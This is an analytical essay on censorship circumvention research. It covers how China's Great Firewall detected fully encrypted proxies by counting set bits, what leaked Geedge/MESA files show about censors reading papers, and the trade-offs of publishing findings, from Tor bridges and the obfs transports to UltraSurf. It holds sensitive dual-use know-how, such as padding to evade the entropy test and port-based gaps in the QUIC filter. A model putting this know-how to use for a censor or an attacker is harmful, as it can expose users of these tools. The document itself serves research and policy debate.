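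Random data rarely escapes this test by chance. The average over *n* random bytes has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), which is 0.2 for a packet of 50 bytes. The cutoffs are then three standard deviations from the mean, so only about 0.3% of packets fall outside them. For packets of 100 bytes, about one in 40,000 do. But a developer can deliberately lower the average by adding zero bytes. With *k* zero bytes added to *n* random ones, the average is about 4*n*/(*n* + *k*), which reaches 3.4 once *k* is about 18% of *n*.

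Wu and colleagues discovered the rule by sending packets that each consisted of one byte repeated 100 times, for all 256 possible bytes. Only 40 of the bytes triggered blocking, and every one of them had exactly four set bits. The other 30 bytes with four set bits are printable characters, which led the team to the exemptions for readable text. A byte with seven set bits and a byte with one each passed when repeated alone, but the GFW blocked a packet that alternated between them, which averages four set bits per byte.

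Academics had published the idea behind this test years earlier. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on recognising obfs4 traffic by the length and randomness of a connection's first packet, and a 2017 demonstration program that recognised Shadowsocks by the randomness of the first three packets. Two other groups had tested obfs4 traffic by counting single bits. Since May 2019, the GFW had been using the length and randomness of the first packet to choose which servers to probe, the same two features as in the 2015 paper. This is a closer match than anything in the 2017 study.

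Even so, the censor may have reached the idea on its own. Randomness is the most conspicuous feature of fully encrypted traffic, so a competent engineer trying to detect it would probably test for randomness without reading any paper. The censor also had good reason to start blocking without probing first, because Shadowsocks and similar tools had adopted designs that resisted probes, and from September 2020 they worked in China again. The new blocking began around a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee on November 8–11, 2021, so politics may have determined the date.

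The workarounds are evidence that the censor does not learn quickly. Developers began deploying them in January 2022, and Wu and colleagues say the workarounds helped millions of users. They reportedly still worked when the team repeated its experiments on February 16, 2023, and found all the detection rules unchanged. Shadowsocks publishes its code, so for about thirteen months anyone at the censor could have read how it was evading the blocking. Either nobody looked, or those who did decided not to act, perhaps because dropping an exemption for readable text would have exposed more harmless traffic to blocking.

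Those thirteen months are better evidence about software than about papers. The finished paper includes the February 2023 test, so it can't have been available during the period it describes. The GFW then dropped the rule in March 2023, so no one could observe whether the censor would have used the paper to repair it.

### Attacks that censors left alone

If censors took their methods from academic papers, the attacks in those papers should turn up in real networks. *Towards Grounding Censorship Circumvention in Empiricism* (Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues, 2016) compared 55 circumvention systems and evaluations with 31 studies of real censors, and with bug reports and blog posts in which developers described being blocked. It found less overlap between the attacks in papers and those used by real censors than one might expect.

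Researchers often asked whether a censor could recognise a tool from its traffic during use, but censors usually acted earlier, when users were looking for a proxy or connecting to one. In late 2009, for example, China blocked the Tor relays on the public list. When Tor introduced bridges, the censor collected their addresses one by one from the service that gave them out. Researchers also studied complex traffic analysis and attacks that tampered with packets at full network speed, while censors preferred simple filters and active probes. Many of the attacks in the literature could mistake an ordinary lost packet for a sign of circumvention. Censors avoided such attacks because they would have cut off permitted traffic.

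This suggests that a paper about a resource-intensive or error-prone attack gives a censor little that it will use soon, though Tschantz and colleagues wrote that such papers could help developers prepare for more advanced censors. Their comparison is ten years old and could include only blocking that someone had noticed, so it may have missed subtle attacks that passed for bad connections. The 2021 rule was the first known case of a censor blocking fully encrypted proxies in real time from traffic analysis alone, which is closer to what academics had been studying. It still fits the older pattern in one respect, because counting bits takes about as little computation as traffic analysis can.

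Censors can act much faster when the work is routine. David Fifield and Lynn Tsai showed this in 2016 with new Tor bridges whose addresses the Tor Project built into its browser, where anyone could find them. China blocked the bridges after delays of 2 to 36 days, and only after the finished software was released, although the addresses could have been found earlier. Bridges that appeared only in Orbot, a version of Tor for phones, stayed unblocked.

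The most likely explanation is that someone extracted addresses from each new browser release and paid less attention to other sources. But a censor can block another address with a system it already has, whereas to exploit a new detection method it must write code, test it and install it on equipment that handles a country's traffic. Wang and colleagues expected such changes to take months, if not years. A developer can therefore expect a censor to block a published address within weeks, but the bridge measurements are little help in predicting how soon it would exploit a published technique.

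### Inside the Geedge and MESA files

On September 11, 2025, the hacktivist group Enlace Hacktivista released about 600 GB of files from Geedge Networks and the MESA Lab. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes the two organisations as a core technical force behind the Great Firewall. MESA, a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering, has existed since 2012. Geedge was founded in 2018. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, and many of its engineers came from MESA. Geedge also sells filtering systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

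Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) confirmed the connection to the live firewall in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. They built a working copy of Geedge's main product from the leaked code, looked for quirks in its behaviour, and found the same quirks in the GFW. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the code matched only one of the three known systems that forge DNS answers for the GFW. Other contractors presumably built the rest, and they may have different reading habits.

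A small collection of saved research papers is the easiest evidence to misread. Lantern (2026) lists two. One presents FS-Net, a method for classifying encrypted traffic that recognised 99.14% of the traffic from 18 applications with a false alarm rate of 0.05%. The other, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2008, took apart the software of the circumvention tool UltraSurf. Both have Chinese authors, and FS-Net comes from the institute that houses MESA, so the collection doesn't show whether the lab reads foreign papers.

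MESA's internal surveys provide better evidence, but most of it is available only in summary. According to Lantern, AI agents wrote each entry in its index from text extracted from the leak, and a person decides which entries to make public. Many entries quote a passage in Chinese, so readers can compare the index's interpretation with the quoted text.

The clearest entry concerns the June 2024 survey that mentions ESNI. The survey covers foreign projects that measure censorship, such as OONI and GFWatch, and papers from the conferences where circumvention researchers publish. In the passage that Lantern quotes, the staff, who build the censor's equipment, say they are collecting outsiders' methods for discovering where the censorship system is, how it works and what it can do. They say they want to help strengthen the system and reduce the losses that such research causes it.

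A different survey, of active probing, covers foreign work on recognising Shadowsocks, OpenVPN and Tor servers. Its stated purpose is to judge the methods' scientific value and their feasibility "in real projects", according to another passage quoted by Lantern (2026). It also lists the five types of probe that the GFW was known to send, apparently taken from the foreign papers it reviewed. If so, people inside the Chinese censorship industry were learning about their own country's firewall from outsiders. That weakens the common assumption that a paper explaining how a censor works gives the censor nothing new. A contractor who works on one part of the system may not know the rules of a filter that other engineers wrote.

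Some of the staff read papers closely enough to consider whether a method would work in practice. One set of notes concerns a 2024 paper on recognising proxies by the pattern that appears when one encrypted session opens inside another. According to Lantern, the note-taker thought that the GFW would accept the method's false alarm rate, which was below 0.6%, but saw several obstacles. The code had not been released, the method had not been tested on QUIC, and the detection rate fell from 60–80% to 10–30% when a tool combined several streams in one connection. Lantern (2026) also mentions a survey of five outside papers on identifying or blocking Snowflake, and another on new ways of evading censorship.

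There is good evidence that someone at MESA ran at least one foreign circumvention tool against the lab's own traffic inspection engine. Wang and colleagues had released the tool, INTANG, which automatically chose the best decoy for each website. According to Lantern (2026), the engine's test files include a folder named "escape_gfw" containing a traffic recording labelled with INTANG's name. Engineers replay such recordings after changing their software to check that it still works. The file name doesn't show when any such test happened, whether the engine caught the decoys, or whether anyone improved the engine as a result.

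Students at the institute worked on related problems. For a thesis, one student built software to generate evasive traffic, drawing on Geneva, a University of Maryland program that automatically searches for ways past a censor. The student tested it on filtering systems, including that of an unnamed country, and recommended defences. The student had to change the thesis title because the examiners found the term "censorship middlebox" too sensitive, according to Lantern's *Middlebox / TCP normalization*. Another research note reported almost perfect detection of Geneva's traffic, mainly because its flows averaged about 150 bytes, against 1,000 to 30,000 for normal traffic (Lantern, 2026). That result may not carry over to live networks, because test requests tend to be short and someone using the same technique to load a news page would produce much larger flows.

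A student report from 2024 proposed ways to recognise the probes that OONI, Censored Planet and GFWatch use to measure censorship, for instance by flagging an address once it had sent a single destination queries about 500 to 2,000 different domains. Papers on censorship measurement usually describe how they sent their probes so that others can repeat the work. If a censor used those descriptions to identify the probes, it could block them or send false answers, and the public would know less about what the censor was blocking. Publication would then harm later researchers before it harmed any tool's users.

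MESA's staff also publish their own research. Lantern (2026) describes an internal talk about the lab's 2024 conference paper on identifying VPN servers, which used the group's own traffic logs, a kind of data that foreign academics rarely have. One of the paper's clues was a port that was visibly carrying traffic but did not respond when the researchers contacted it. The lab also tested evasion methods. In one of its notes, it tried eight ways of disguising a web request and found that two worked against China's filter, fewer than against the Russian and Indian systems it tested. A gap that closes after a foreign paper appears may therefore be one that the lab had already found.

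Much of what Geedge learned, according to the leaked files, came from studying software. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a Geedge program called AppSketch, which extracted the domains, addresses and other characteristics of VPN apps so that the company could block them. The paper also reports that the leak contained a list of NordVPN's servers and plug-ins for finding VPN hosts. According to Lantern's summary of press reports on the leak, Geedge listed nine commercial VPNs as "resolved", meaning that staff had instructions for identifying their traffic. After the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the company built a tool to detect the servers that Psiphon's app contacts, and OONI found access to Psiphon there "highly limited" between June 2024 and March 2025. Geedge needed only a copy of the app for this work, so a developer who withholds a paper but releases the software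 still gives the censor something to study.

Based on its entries, Lantern advises developers to assume that engineers close to the GFW read and act on conference papers "within roughly a publishing cycle". The entries support the claim about reading for one important contractor, and they also document evaluation and testing. But none of them connects a particular foreign paper to a change in the deployed firewall, and the workarounds for the 2021 rule kept working for a year even though their code was public. A safer assumption is that the censor's engineers will probably read the paper, may test what is in it, and will deploy a response only if the gain seems worth the work.

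### What before-and-after timing can prove

The files don't cover deployed changes, so the last part of the estimate still depends on dates, and the length of time after publication matters a lot. Suppose a part of the firewall changes at random times, on average λ times a year, for reasons unrelated to research. The probability of at least one such change within *T* years of a paper's publication is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). If the average is one change every two years, there is an 84% chance of an unrelated change in the 44 months between the August 2013 paper and the tests that began in April 2017. The chance of one within a month of a paper's publication is only 4%.

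Given these figures, observing a change in the 2017 case would multiply the odds that publication was responsible by at most 1/0.84, or about 1.2, even if publication were certain to cause a change in that period. A change within a month would multiply them by up to 24. The rate of one change every two years is only an illustration, because nobody outside the censor knows the true rate, and it surely differs between parts of the system.

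A specific match is stronger evidence than a general one. If only one unrelated change in five would defeat the published trick, the chance of a coincidence over the 44 months falls from 84% to 31%, and the multiplier rises to about 3. The unrepaired checksum flaw is therefore informative, because engineers following the published methods, unlike engineers fixing lost-packet problems, had a reason to fix it along with the other flaws.

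The same reasoning applies when the censor changes nothing. If the censor closed public gaps after three months on average, a workaround would have about a 1% chance of lasting thirteen months. If it took two years on average, the chance would be 58%. The survival of the workarounds therefore makes a quick, automatic response very unlikely in that case, but it is compatible with a slow response, or with a censor that learns something and waits. An agency may save a new way of blocking for a politically sensitive week, and then the delay depends on the political calendar as well as on how long the engineering takes.

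Even if a censor changes its blocking soon after a paper is published, and the change closely matches the paper's findings, that doesn't show that the censor learned from the paper. Developers often release a fix at about the time researchers publish the finding behind it, users discuss both online, and the altered traffic starts crossing the firewall immediately. The censor could have learned from any of these. The paper is the most likely source only when the change closes a gap that the paper described and no tool had yet used.

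Researchers also tend to repeat tests of methods that they or their colleagues have published, so they notice when one fails. A gap that nobody has written about can close without anyone recording it. As a result, the literature probably contains too many cases in which a change seems to follow a paper. A research group could correct for this by finding several similar gaps, publishing a random half of them and monitoring them all to see which the censor closes first. But such gaps are scarce, and keeping any of them secret would deny people in China a workaround.

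## Weighing publication when the censor has more people and money

A researcher who expects the censor to read a paper may still have good reason to publish it, if it helps the people who build circumvention tools more than it helps the censor. Researchers who defend publication this way usually point to how unequal the two sides are. Their argument has four steps:

1. The censor can find most flaws by itself, because it employs engineers and can see all the traffic.
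2. Tool developers mostly can't, because they are scattered, short of time and often unpaid.
3. A public finding therefore adds more to the developers' knowledge than to the censor's.
4. Users gain more from what the developers learn than they lose from what the censor learns.

The claim about users needs separate support, because developers may learn a lot from a paper but have no time to act on it, while a censor may learn one small thing and use it immediately.

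### What authors have assumed about the censor's knowledge

Early papers made a more modest case. In October 2011 the hacktivist group Telecomix released logs from seven devices that Syria had used to filter the country's web traffic. Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues analysed the 751 million requests in those logs in *Censorship in the Wild* (2014). They acknowledged that their work "may be beneficial to entities on either side of censorship", but argued that it could help people design better tools. They didn't argue that the Syrian authorities already knew what the paper reported.

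The researchers who studied Syria's filtering logs could have argued that the censor would learn nothing new from their paper, since the logs had been the censor's own. Outsiders normally see only the responses to requests they send themselves, while the censor sees everyone's. But a censor may never have analysed its data, so a paper that lists faults in its filtering can help it fix them. Syria's devices, for example, blocked any request containing the word "proxy", including harmless queries from Google's browser toolbar and some advertising. One device blocked Tor for several days while others let it through.

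In *Automated Discovery of Internet Censorship by Web Crawling*, Darer, Farnan and Wright (2018) acknowledged a more direct danger, that a censor could use their method to find more sites to block. Their program started from sites known to be blocked, followed the links on them, and used DNS servers inside the country to check which of the linked sites were blocked too. Leaving aside the thousand most popular sites, it found 1,454 blocked domains in China, against 127 on the most widely used public list. They wrote that they could not rule out censors doing the same, because censors seldom publish how their systems work. They went ahead because the data would be valuable to the public and the method did not put individuals at risk. They could also have used the resource argument, since a state that can filter a country's traffic can probably write or buy a web crawler.

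In 2025, Zohaib and colleagues judged that the censor had probably already noticed that moderate traffic weakened its QUIC filter. This is plausible, because the filter blocked a smaller share of connections at busy times of day, and its operators could have seen that in their monitoring. The researchers conceded that after publication the censor would also know that others were aware of the weakness, which might prompt it to repair the filter.

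Habib and colleagues went furthest, judging that the Chinese authorities knew far more about airports than the researchers did. They had good evidence that the business is not secret. Operators post video tutorials on how to run an airport, the software is on GitHub, airports are advertised in Telegram channels with thousands of members, and the authorities regularly shut airports down and prosecute the people behind them.

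However, the authors withheld their list of airport portals and the fingerprints used to find them. Releasing the list would have done no harm if the authorities had already known everything in the study. The authors' caution makes sense if the authorities understand the business in general but have not found all 3,431 airports in the study. It is therefore much safer to assume that the censor already knows how something works than to assume that it already has a particular list or a working detector.

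There is also direct evidence that people who build circumvention tools lack time. In October 2022, after the GFW had begun blocking many tools on a large scale, two anonymous authors released a version of Shadowsocks with a workaround. They explained in GFW Report's *Sharing a modified Shadowsocks* that they had not had time to support the newest Shadowsocks encryption or to add the change to the normal software as an option. They had no iPhone version and asked for volunteers to write one. They understood the filter very well but lacked programmers, whom a paper can't supply.

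### Why a censor that knows about a gap may leave it open

A second argument for publication is that censors have limited resources and slow bureaucracies, whereas tools can update in days. This can hold even though the censor has more people and money, if closing a gap across a whole country's network takes much more work than finding one.

A model by Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship*, helps to separate these expenses. The censor recognises forbidden traffic by a set of features, such as packet lengths or the opening bytes of a connection. In each development cycle it pays for four things:

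- mistakes, both missed traffic and collateral damage;
- measuring the traffic;
- storing what it measures, which costs more if a feature depends on many packets;
- building detectors for features it has not used before.

Suppose a new detector would save the censor *B* by reducing mistakes, and would cost *R* to run and *D* to develop. The censor should build it if *B* > *R* + *D*. A paper that explains the detector reduces *D* but not *R*, so it changes the decision only if *B* is smaller than *R* + *D* but larger than *R* plus the remaining development cost. The censor will ignore the paper if the detector is too expensive to run, and will only save some time if the detector was already worth building.

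Tschantz and colleagues did not try to estimate these costs for any real censor, so we can't tell from the model how often a paper would change a censor's decision. In *Censorship Arms Race*, Afroz, Fifield and colleagues surveyed known attempts to block Tor and concluded that censors probably care more about running costs than development costs. If so, development costs seldom determine a censor's decision, and papers seldom change it. But the researchers also observed that censors are willing to search for the simplest features that work. A paper that describes a detector with low running costs saves them that search.

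The censor may knowingly accept a gap in its QUIC filter to limit the filter's workload. Zohaib and colleagues found that the GFW inspects a packet only if its source port (a number identifying the sending program) is higher than its destination port. On an American university's network, this rule would have saved the filter from looking up about 70% of packets of the relevant type, while still catching 92% of the packets that open a QUIC connection. But a proxy can escape the filter by listening on a high-numbered port, and the GFW would have to inspect far more traffic to close that gap.

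Developers can move fast. On May 23, 2025, quic-go, a software library that many tools use, released a version that splits the site's name into pieces the GFW did not reassemble. By June 7, four popular circumvention tools had released versions that used it. These dates leave out the work before quic-go's release and the time users took to install the updates. The developers made the change before the paper came out because the researchers had contacted them privately. Their speed is therefore at least as good a reason to tell developers privately as to publish.

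The evidence that censors are slow varies in quality. Zohaib and colleagues point out that earlier workarounds had kept working against the firewall for years. Their evidence about the bureaucracy behind the firewall is weaker, because it comes from an October 2022 post by anonymous anti-censorship researchers who were well informed but were writing from outside the censor's organisation.

A gap may also stay open because few people use it. The 2014 modeling paper mentions that a censor may leave an easily blocked tool alone because it is too unpopular to deserve attention. If publication brings a workaround to millions of people, *B* rises and closing the gap becomes worthwhile, even if nobody at the censor reads the paper.

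### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher has found a gap in a firewall. Sharing it privately with a few developers would help 1 million users for 24 months before the censor closes it, a total of 24 million user-months. Publishing it would help 5 million users until the censor closes it, which is 5*T* million user-months if that takes *T* months. Publication therefore provides more user-months if the gap stays open for more than 24/5 = 4.8 months after publication.

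An audience of 5 million is realistic. In February 2025, more than 6 million people in China were using tools supported by a single American fund, according to the Benton Institute's *President Trump ends program millions in China use for internet, worrying Congress*.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Publication does better if the gap lasts more than |
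|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 months |
| The censor would have found and closed the gap by itself after 12 months | 2.4 months |
| The paper also helps the censor cut off 2 million other users for 6 months | 7.2 months |
| Tools take 3 months to adopt a published workaround, but no time to adopt a private one | 7.8 months |
| Developers are so short of time that publication reaches only 2 million users | 12 months |
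| Private sharing reaches 4 million users | 19.2 months |

Whether to publish depends most on how many users private sharing can reach. If a handful of developers serve most users, a researcher can get most of the benefit by writing to them. But the operators of "airports", the paid proxy services popular in China, are anonymous, so publication may be the only way to tell them about a workaround.

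Anonymity creates the opposite problem when the finding is a security flaw in the airports' own software. Habib and colleagues report that 95% of the airports they found built their customer portals on one of two templates, so a single flaw could expose the customers of hundreds of businesses. Publishing the flaw would alert thieves and police as well as operators, and customers can't easily tell whether their operator has applied a fix.

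The example also assumes that the gap lasts equally long however many people use it, which is doubtful. If a censor closed gaps faster in proportion to the number of users, five times as many people would have the gap for a fifth as long, and the total would be 24 million user-months either way. Publication yields more user-months only if it increases the number of users by a larger factor than it increases the censor's speed.

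However, a researcher doesn't need to be confident that the gap will last in order to publish. Suppose that publication leads the censor to close the gap after one month with probability *p*, and that it otherwise lasts the full 24 months. Its average lifetime is then 24 − 23*p* months, which exceeds 4.8 months as long as *p* is below about 83%. Someone who thinks a quick repair is likely could still reasonably publish, because the gap would last 24 times as long if that repair didn't happen.

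This calculation weights every month equally, but access matters more during protests. If a month of protests a year from now counted as ten ordinary months, private sharing would be worth 33 million user-months. A published gap that the censor closed before the protests would have to last more than 6.6 months to do better.

### When the censor gains more than the developers

The resource argument works well for a paper about the censor's own filter, which some of the censor's engineers presumably understand. It works less well for a paper that presents a new way to detect a tool, because the censor may not have thought of the method and the tool's developers may not be able to fix the weakness. In the model, such a paper lowers *D*, especially when it comes with working code. A workaround for a quirk in the GFW helps people behind the GFW, but any government can use a method for recognising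 a tool. The fund that supported tools for 6 million people in China also supported tools for 18 million in Iran, so a detector developed by studying China could do more damage elsewhere.

Defenders of such papers reply that a capable state could have found the method alone, as Chen and colleagues argued about Snowflake. They can also say that developers need to know which tools are weak. Tschantz and colleagues proposed judging a tool by the lowest cost to a censor of using features that reliably identify it, and suggested counting the lines of code needed to extract a feature as a rough measure of development cost. This is a sensible way to compare tools, but researchers using it have to look for the same identifying features as the censor. If only the censor looks for them, it may be identifying a tool's users without the users or the developers knowing.

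These replies are convincing when developers can repair the weakness soon, or when the method would need too many resources or make too many errors to run on a national network. They are much less convincing for a detector that needs few resources and exploits something basic to a tool's design. Publishing it tells the public that the tool is weak but also shows the censor how to block it. Developers could get the same information from a private report.

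Whether a censor could find the flaw alone also depends on the censor. China employs researchers for this purpose, but many governments that filter the internet don't have comparable teams. A paper might give them a method they could not have invented. But they would still need engineers to turn the method into working equipment, and a state that lacks researchers often lacks such engineers too. Syria's inconsistent settings suggest that its staff had trouble even with the equipment they already had.

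Smaller states have recognised tools by fine technical details despite their limited expertise. Afroz and colleagues report that in 2012 Ethiopia and Kazakhstan blocked Tor by a detail in the server's first reply when an encrypted session begins. The Philippines blocked Tor that year by the list of encryption methods it used. A government can buy equipment that checks for simple signatures like these one connection at a time, and receive new signatures from the seller.

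Vendors are therefore the more serious problem. In the model, a government that builds its own detector pays all of *D*. A vendor with ten customers can divide the cost among them, so it may profit from developing a detector that no single customer would have funded. One engineer who reads a paper could then affect users in several countries. Chaabane and colleagues report that earlier investigators found 377 devices made by Blue Coat, an American company, in 24 countries. Blue Coat acknowledged that at least 13 of its filtering devices were in Syria but denied having authorised their sale to the government, so a vendor may not know who is using its equipment.

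The usual reply is that vendors can find flaws themselves. Geedge, for example, worked out how to block VPN apps by taking the apps apart, without needing a paper. This supports the claim that the most advanced vendors would find many flaws alone, but smaller vendors may depend more on published work. Repairing a tool also helps users in all the vendor's customer countries at once, but only if someone makes the repair. A researcher who relies on this reply should therefore find out before publication whether the developers have anyone to do it.

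### What the funding cuts change

That has become harder to assume since 2025. The US government had funded much of this work for nearly two decades. heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet blockades*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, puts the total at well over $500 million in ten years, including $94 million in 2024.

On March 14, 2025, President Trump ordered the agency that finances the Open Technology Fund, a nonprofit that pays for circumvention tools, to shrink as far as the law allowed. The agency cancelled the fund's grant the next day, then reportedly withdrew the cancellation later that month, according to The Diplomat (2025). Payments still did not return to normal, and in November a judge ordered the agency to pay nearly $20 million of that year's funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Fund Succeeds in Bid for US Agency's Payments*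 (2025). In March 2026 the same judge ruled that the agency had terminated the grant unlawfully and that the fund must receive $43.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Open Technology Prevails in Dispute With US Media Agency* (2026).

Despite the court victory, by February 2026 some groups that build these tools had laid off staff and others were working without pay, according to The Guardian's *US funding for global internet freedom ‘effectively gutted’*. The National Science Foundation also ended one of the grants behind the QUIC study early, and the researchers say this seriously affected their continuing work. OONI said the cuts had put its ability to continue at risk.

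The cuts affect the steps of the resource argument differently. They don't reduce what the Chinese government can spend on finding flaws. They make developers even less likely to find flaws themselves, so developers learn more from a public finding than before. But the cuts also make developers less able to act on the finding, which is what users need. In the worked example, a team that loses programmers may reach 2 million users instead of 5 million, or take months to adopt a workaround. In either case, the gap has to last longer for publication to be the better choice. The danger is greater still for a paper that describes a new way to detect a tool, because the censor can start using the method before anyone has written a fix.

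Funding may recover, since senators wanted to add $50 million a year for the fund to the annual defense bill, according to *Lame-Duck Lawmakers Plot $50 Million Annual Taxpayer Giveaway To An Untouchable Nonprofit* (DataRepublican, 2026), an opinion column against the proposal. The Senate had not adopted it by December 1, 2026. The column also reports that three tool makers, Psiphon, nthLink and Lantern, received most of the $44 million in contract spending listed in the fund's latest tax filing. Because support is so concentrated, a researcher can reach many users by privately telling a few companies about a finding, and should ask those companies how many engineers they still have.

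Airports depend much less on American grants because their customers pay them. An operator who loses business whenever the GFW blocks Shadowsocks has a commercial reason to adopt a published workaround quickly. But airports also rely on a few open-source toolkits, and a workaround that requires changing one of them would have to wait for its maintainers.

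## Choosing between a public and a secret design

Once the maintainers of an open-source toolkit release a workaround, the censor's engineers can read how it works. Some developers have tried to prevent this by keeping their code and protocols secret, while others, led by the Tor Project, publish nearly everything. The main argument for publishing comes from cryptography and predates the internet.

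### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key far faster than it can design and teach a new cipher. Dingledine applied the principle to software for evading censorship in *Ten things to look for in a circumvention tool* (2010). He advised developers to make the part they must keep secret as small and well understood as possible. If they hide the whole design, only they and their attackers will examine it, and other projects can't learn from it. Dingledine, one of Tor's developers, acknowledged a bias towards tools like Tor.

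The principle applies only partly to circumvention. A cipher works if the enemy can't read the message, even if the enemy knows which cipher it is, but a censor can block a connection without reading it, as soon as it recognises the tool. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) gives two examples involving encrypted traffic. China identified Tor by the unusual list of encryption methods in the client's first message. Iran identified it by the expiry dates on Tor servers' certificates, which were fairly near, while most commercial sites chose dates many years away.

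The censor needs a practical test that often flags the tool's traffic and rarely flags traffic the censor wants to permit. The designer of a cipher can make an attacker's chance of guessing the key as small as desired by using a longer key. But the designer of a circumvention tool controls only the tool's traffic. The permitted traffic depends on what millions of other people send, so no key length can guarantee that the two look alike. A public design also gives the censor an exact description of the tool's traffic.

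Publishing a design therefore has a drawback in circumvention that it doesn't have in cryptography. The drawback is often small, because a censor can usually download the tool and record its traffic anyway.

### Tor's public code and secret addresses

Dingledine and Mathewson, in *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system* (2006), worked out which parts of Tor to hide. They kept the code and design public so that users could check whether Tor was safe, or pay an expert to check, but they hid the addresses of bridges, which are unlisted entry servers. A central server called the bridge authority would keep track of bridges and give out a bridge's current details only to someone who already knew its identity key, so nobody could request the whole list.

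New users still needed a way to get their first bridge address. Dingledine and Mathewson proposed that the authority hash each bridge's identity key together with a secret only the authority knew, and use the first three bits of the result to assign the bridge to one of eight pools. One pool would release different bridges in each time slot, perhaps an hour long. Another would choose a bridge based on the requester's network, so that someone controlling 256 neighbouring IP addresses counted as one user. A third would combine both rules. Three more would distribute addresses, one each through a mailing list, replies to email accounts at providers that limit sign-ups, and trusted people in the censored country. The last two pools would stay in reserve.

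The scheme closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Anyone can read it, but a censor can't predict which pool a bridge will join without the authority's secret. If the censor emptied all six active pools, about a quarter of the bridges would remain.

A bridge's address is harder to protect than a key, because the authority has to give it to strangers and the censor can pose as one. If a pool holds *N* bridges and each request returns one at random, *k* requests reveal *N*[1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*k*] bridges on average. With 1,000 bridges, 1,000 requests reveal about 632 and 3,000 reveal about 950. The pools therefore protect bridges only if they make repeated requests difficult.

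Bridges passed their first large test in September 2009, when tens of thousands of users in China moved to them from the public relays, according to Dingledine. The censor later collected bridge addresses too.

Dingledine and Mathewson had also foreseen that a censor might scan the internet for machines that answered like bridges. They suggested giving users a password along with the bridge's address. To anyone without the password, the bridge might behave like an ordinary, unconfigured web server. Several years passed before Tor's disguises used a similar solution.

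### From obfs2 to obfs4

The obfs family of pluggable transports makes every byte of a connection look random. Each new version fixed a weakness that anyone could find in the previous version's published design.

In obfs2, released in 2012 to disguise Tor traffic, each side began by sending 16 random bytes and encrypted its next bytes with a key calculated from them. A censor that had read the specification could take the first 16 bytes of any connection, derive the key, decrypt the next four bytes and compare them with a fixed value. About one in 4.3 billion unrelated connections would match by chance. Since the design contained no secret, it could hide Tor only from a censor that had not read the specification or did not want to do the calculation on every connection.

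obfs3, the successor to obfs2, used a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two computers agree on a key that an observer can't work out from their messages. It also made those messages look random. But an obfs3 bridge would complete the exchange with anybody, so a censor could still identify it by active probing. The Great Firewall (GFW) sent probes for both versions.

ScrambleSuit, a related transport from 2013, added the missing secret. Users received it along with the bridge's address, and the bridge did not respond to anyone who could not prove they knew it. ScrambleSuit also varied the sizes and timing of packets, which earlier versions had left largely unchanged. However, the user and the bridge held the same secret, so a censor that obtained it by posing as a user could impersonate the bridge.

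In 2014, obfs4 instead gave users the bridge's public key and kept the private key on the bridge. A censor that obtains the public key can confirm that the address belongs to a bridge, but can't impersonate the bridge.

The obfs series is evidence for publishing the design, since its developers made each version safer by adding or improving a small secret instead of hiding the code. But a secret can't fix the remaining weakness, which is that random bytes don't look like any ordinary protocol. Dixon and colleagues observe that the approach assumes the censor permits whatever it doesn't recognise. China's 2021 rule against fully encrypted traffic broke that assumption. Khattak and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that identified disguised protocols with 94% accuracy from the randomness of the first packet alone. Timing and packet length were less accurate, at 89% and 16%, even when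 measured over whole connections.

### Imitating a permitted protocol

A censorship circumvention tool can imitate a protocol that the censor permits. *StegoTorus* (2012) describes a system that made Tor traffic resemble ordinary web traffic and spread it over many short connections. Another system, SkypeMorph, imitated Skype calls.

In *The Parrot Is Dead* (2013), Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov argued that imitation is fundamentally flawed because an imitator will never reproduce everything a real program does. According to Dixon and colleagues, StegoTorus left out most of the web protocol it was copying. An imitator may also send messages that are correct individually but make no sense in sequence, for example by answering one page request with another.

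The censor has the easier task because it needs to find only one reliable difference. A developer who has a 95% chance of getting each of 40 independent details right has only a 13% chance of getting them all right. A public design can shorten the search further by showing which details the developer left out.

However, the evidence doesn't show that imitation always fails in practice. The 2013 paper tested simulated stand-ins because none of the systems it attacked was in use. It also didn't measure how much genuine traffic its tests would misidentify. Later researchers found that some of the tests would wrongly flag 37% of genuine traffic. If one connection in 10,000 came from the tool, a censor using such a test would block about 3,700 innocent connections for every one it caught. Other tests seemed to avoid this problem, and a censor would need only one of them to block the tool.

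Tunnelling, which meek and Snowflake use, avoids many of these errors by sending traffic through a real implementation of the permitted protocol. A censor that knows the design still has to distinguish the tool's use of the technology from everyone else's. Small differences can remain, though. Lantern's *Bridges / private relays*, a collection of research summaries, describes a user's test in Russia which indicated that the filter there was targeting the opening message of Snowflake's encrypted channel.

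Developers of tunnelling tools lose little by publishing their designs. A censor willing to block video calls can stop Snowflake without reading its code.

### UltraSurf and Haystack

UltraSurf is the best-documented closed tool. Its maker, UltraReach, called it "untraceable", "unblockable" and "invisible" on its website. Jacob Appelbaum, who worked for Tor, spent several months in 2011 reverse-engineering the program and announced the results in the Tor Project's *Ultrasurf* (2012). He concluded that all these claims were false or misleading. A censor could detect and block UltraSurf with commercial equipment of a kind already installed in Syria. UltraReach also admitted to him that it kept logs identifying users and had given some to law enforcement.

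Appelbaum found cryptographic keys built into UltraSurf, and the lead developer confirmed this. The program also lacked forward secrecy, which stops someone who steals a server's long-term key from decrypting traffic recorded earlier. Appelbaum believed UltraSurf had lacked it for a decade. Outside cryptographers would probably have noticed the omission quickly if UltraReach had published its protocol.

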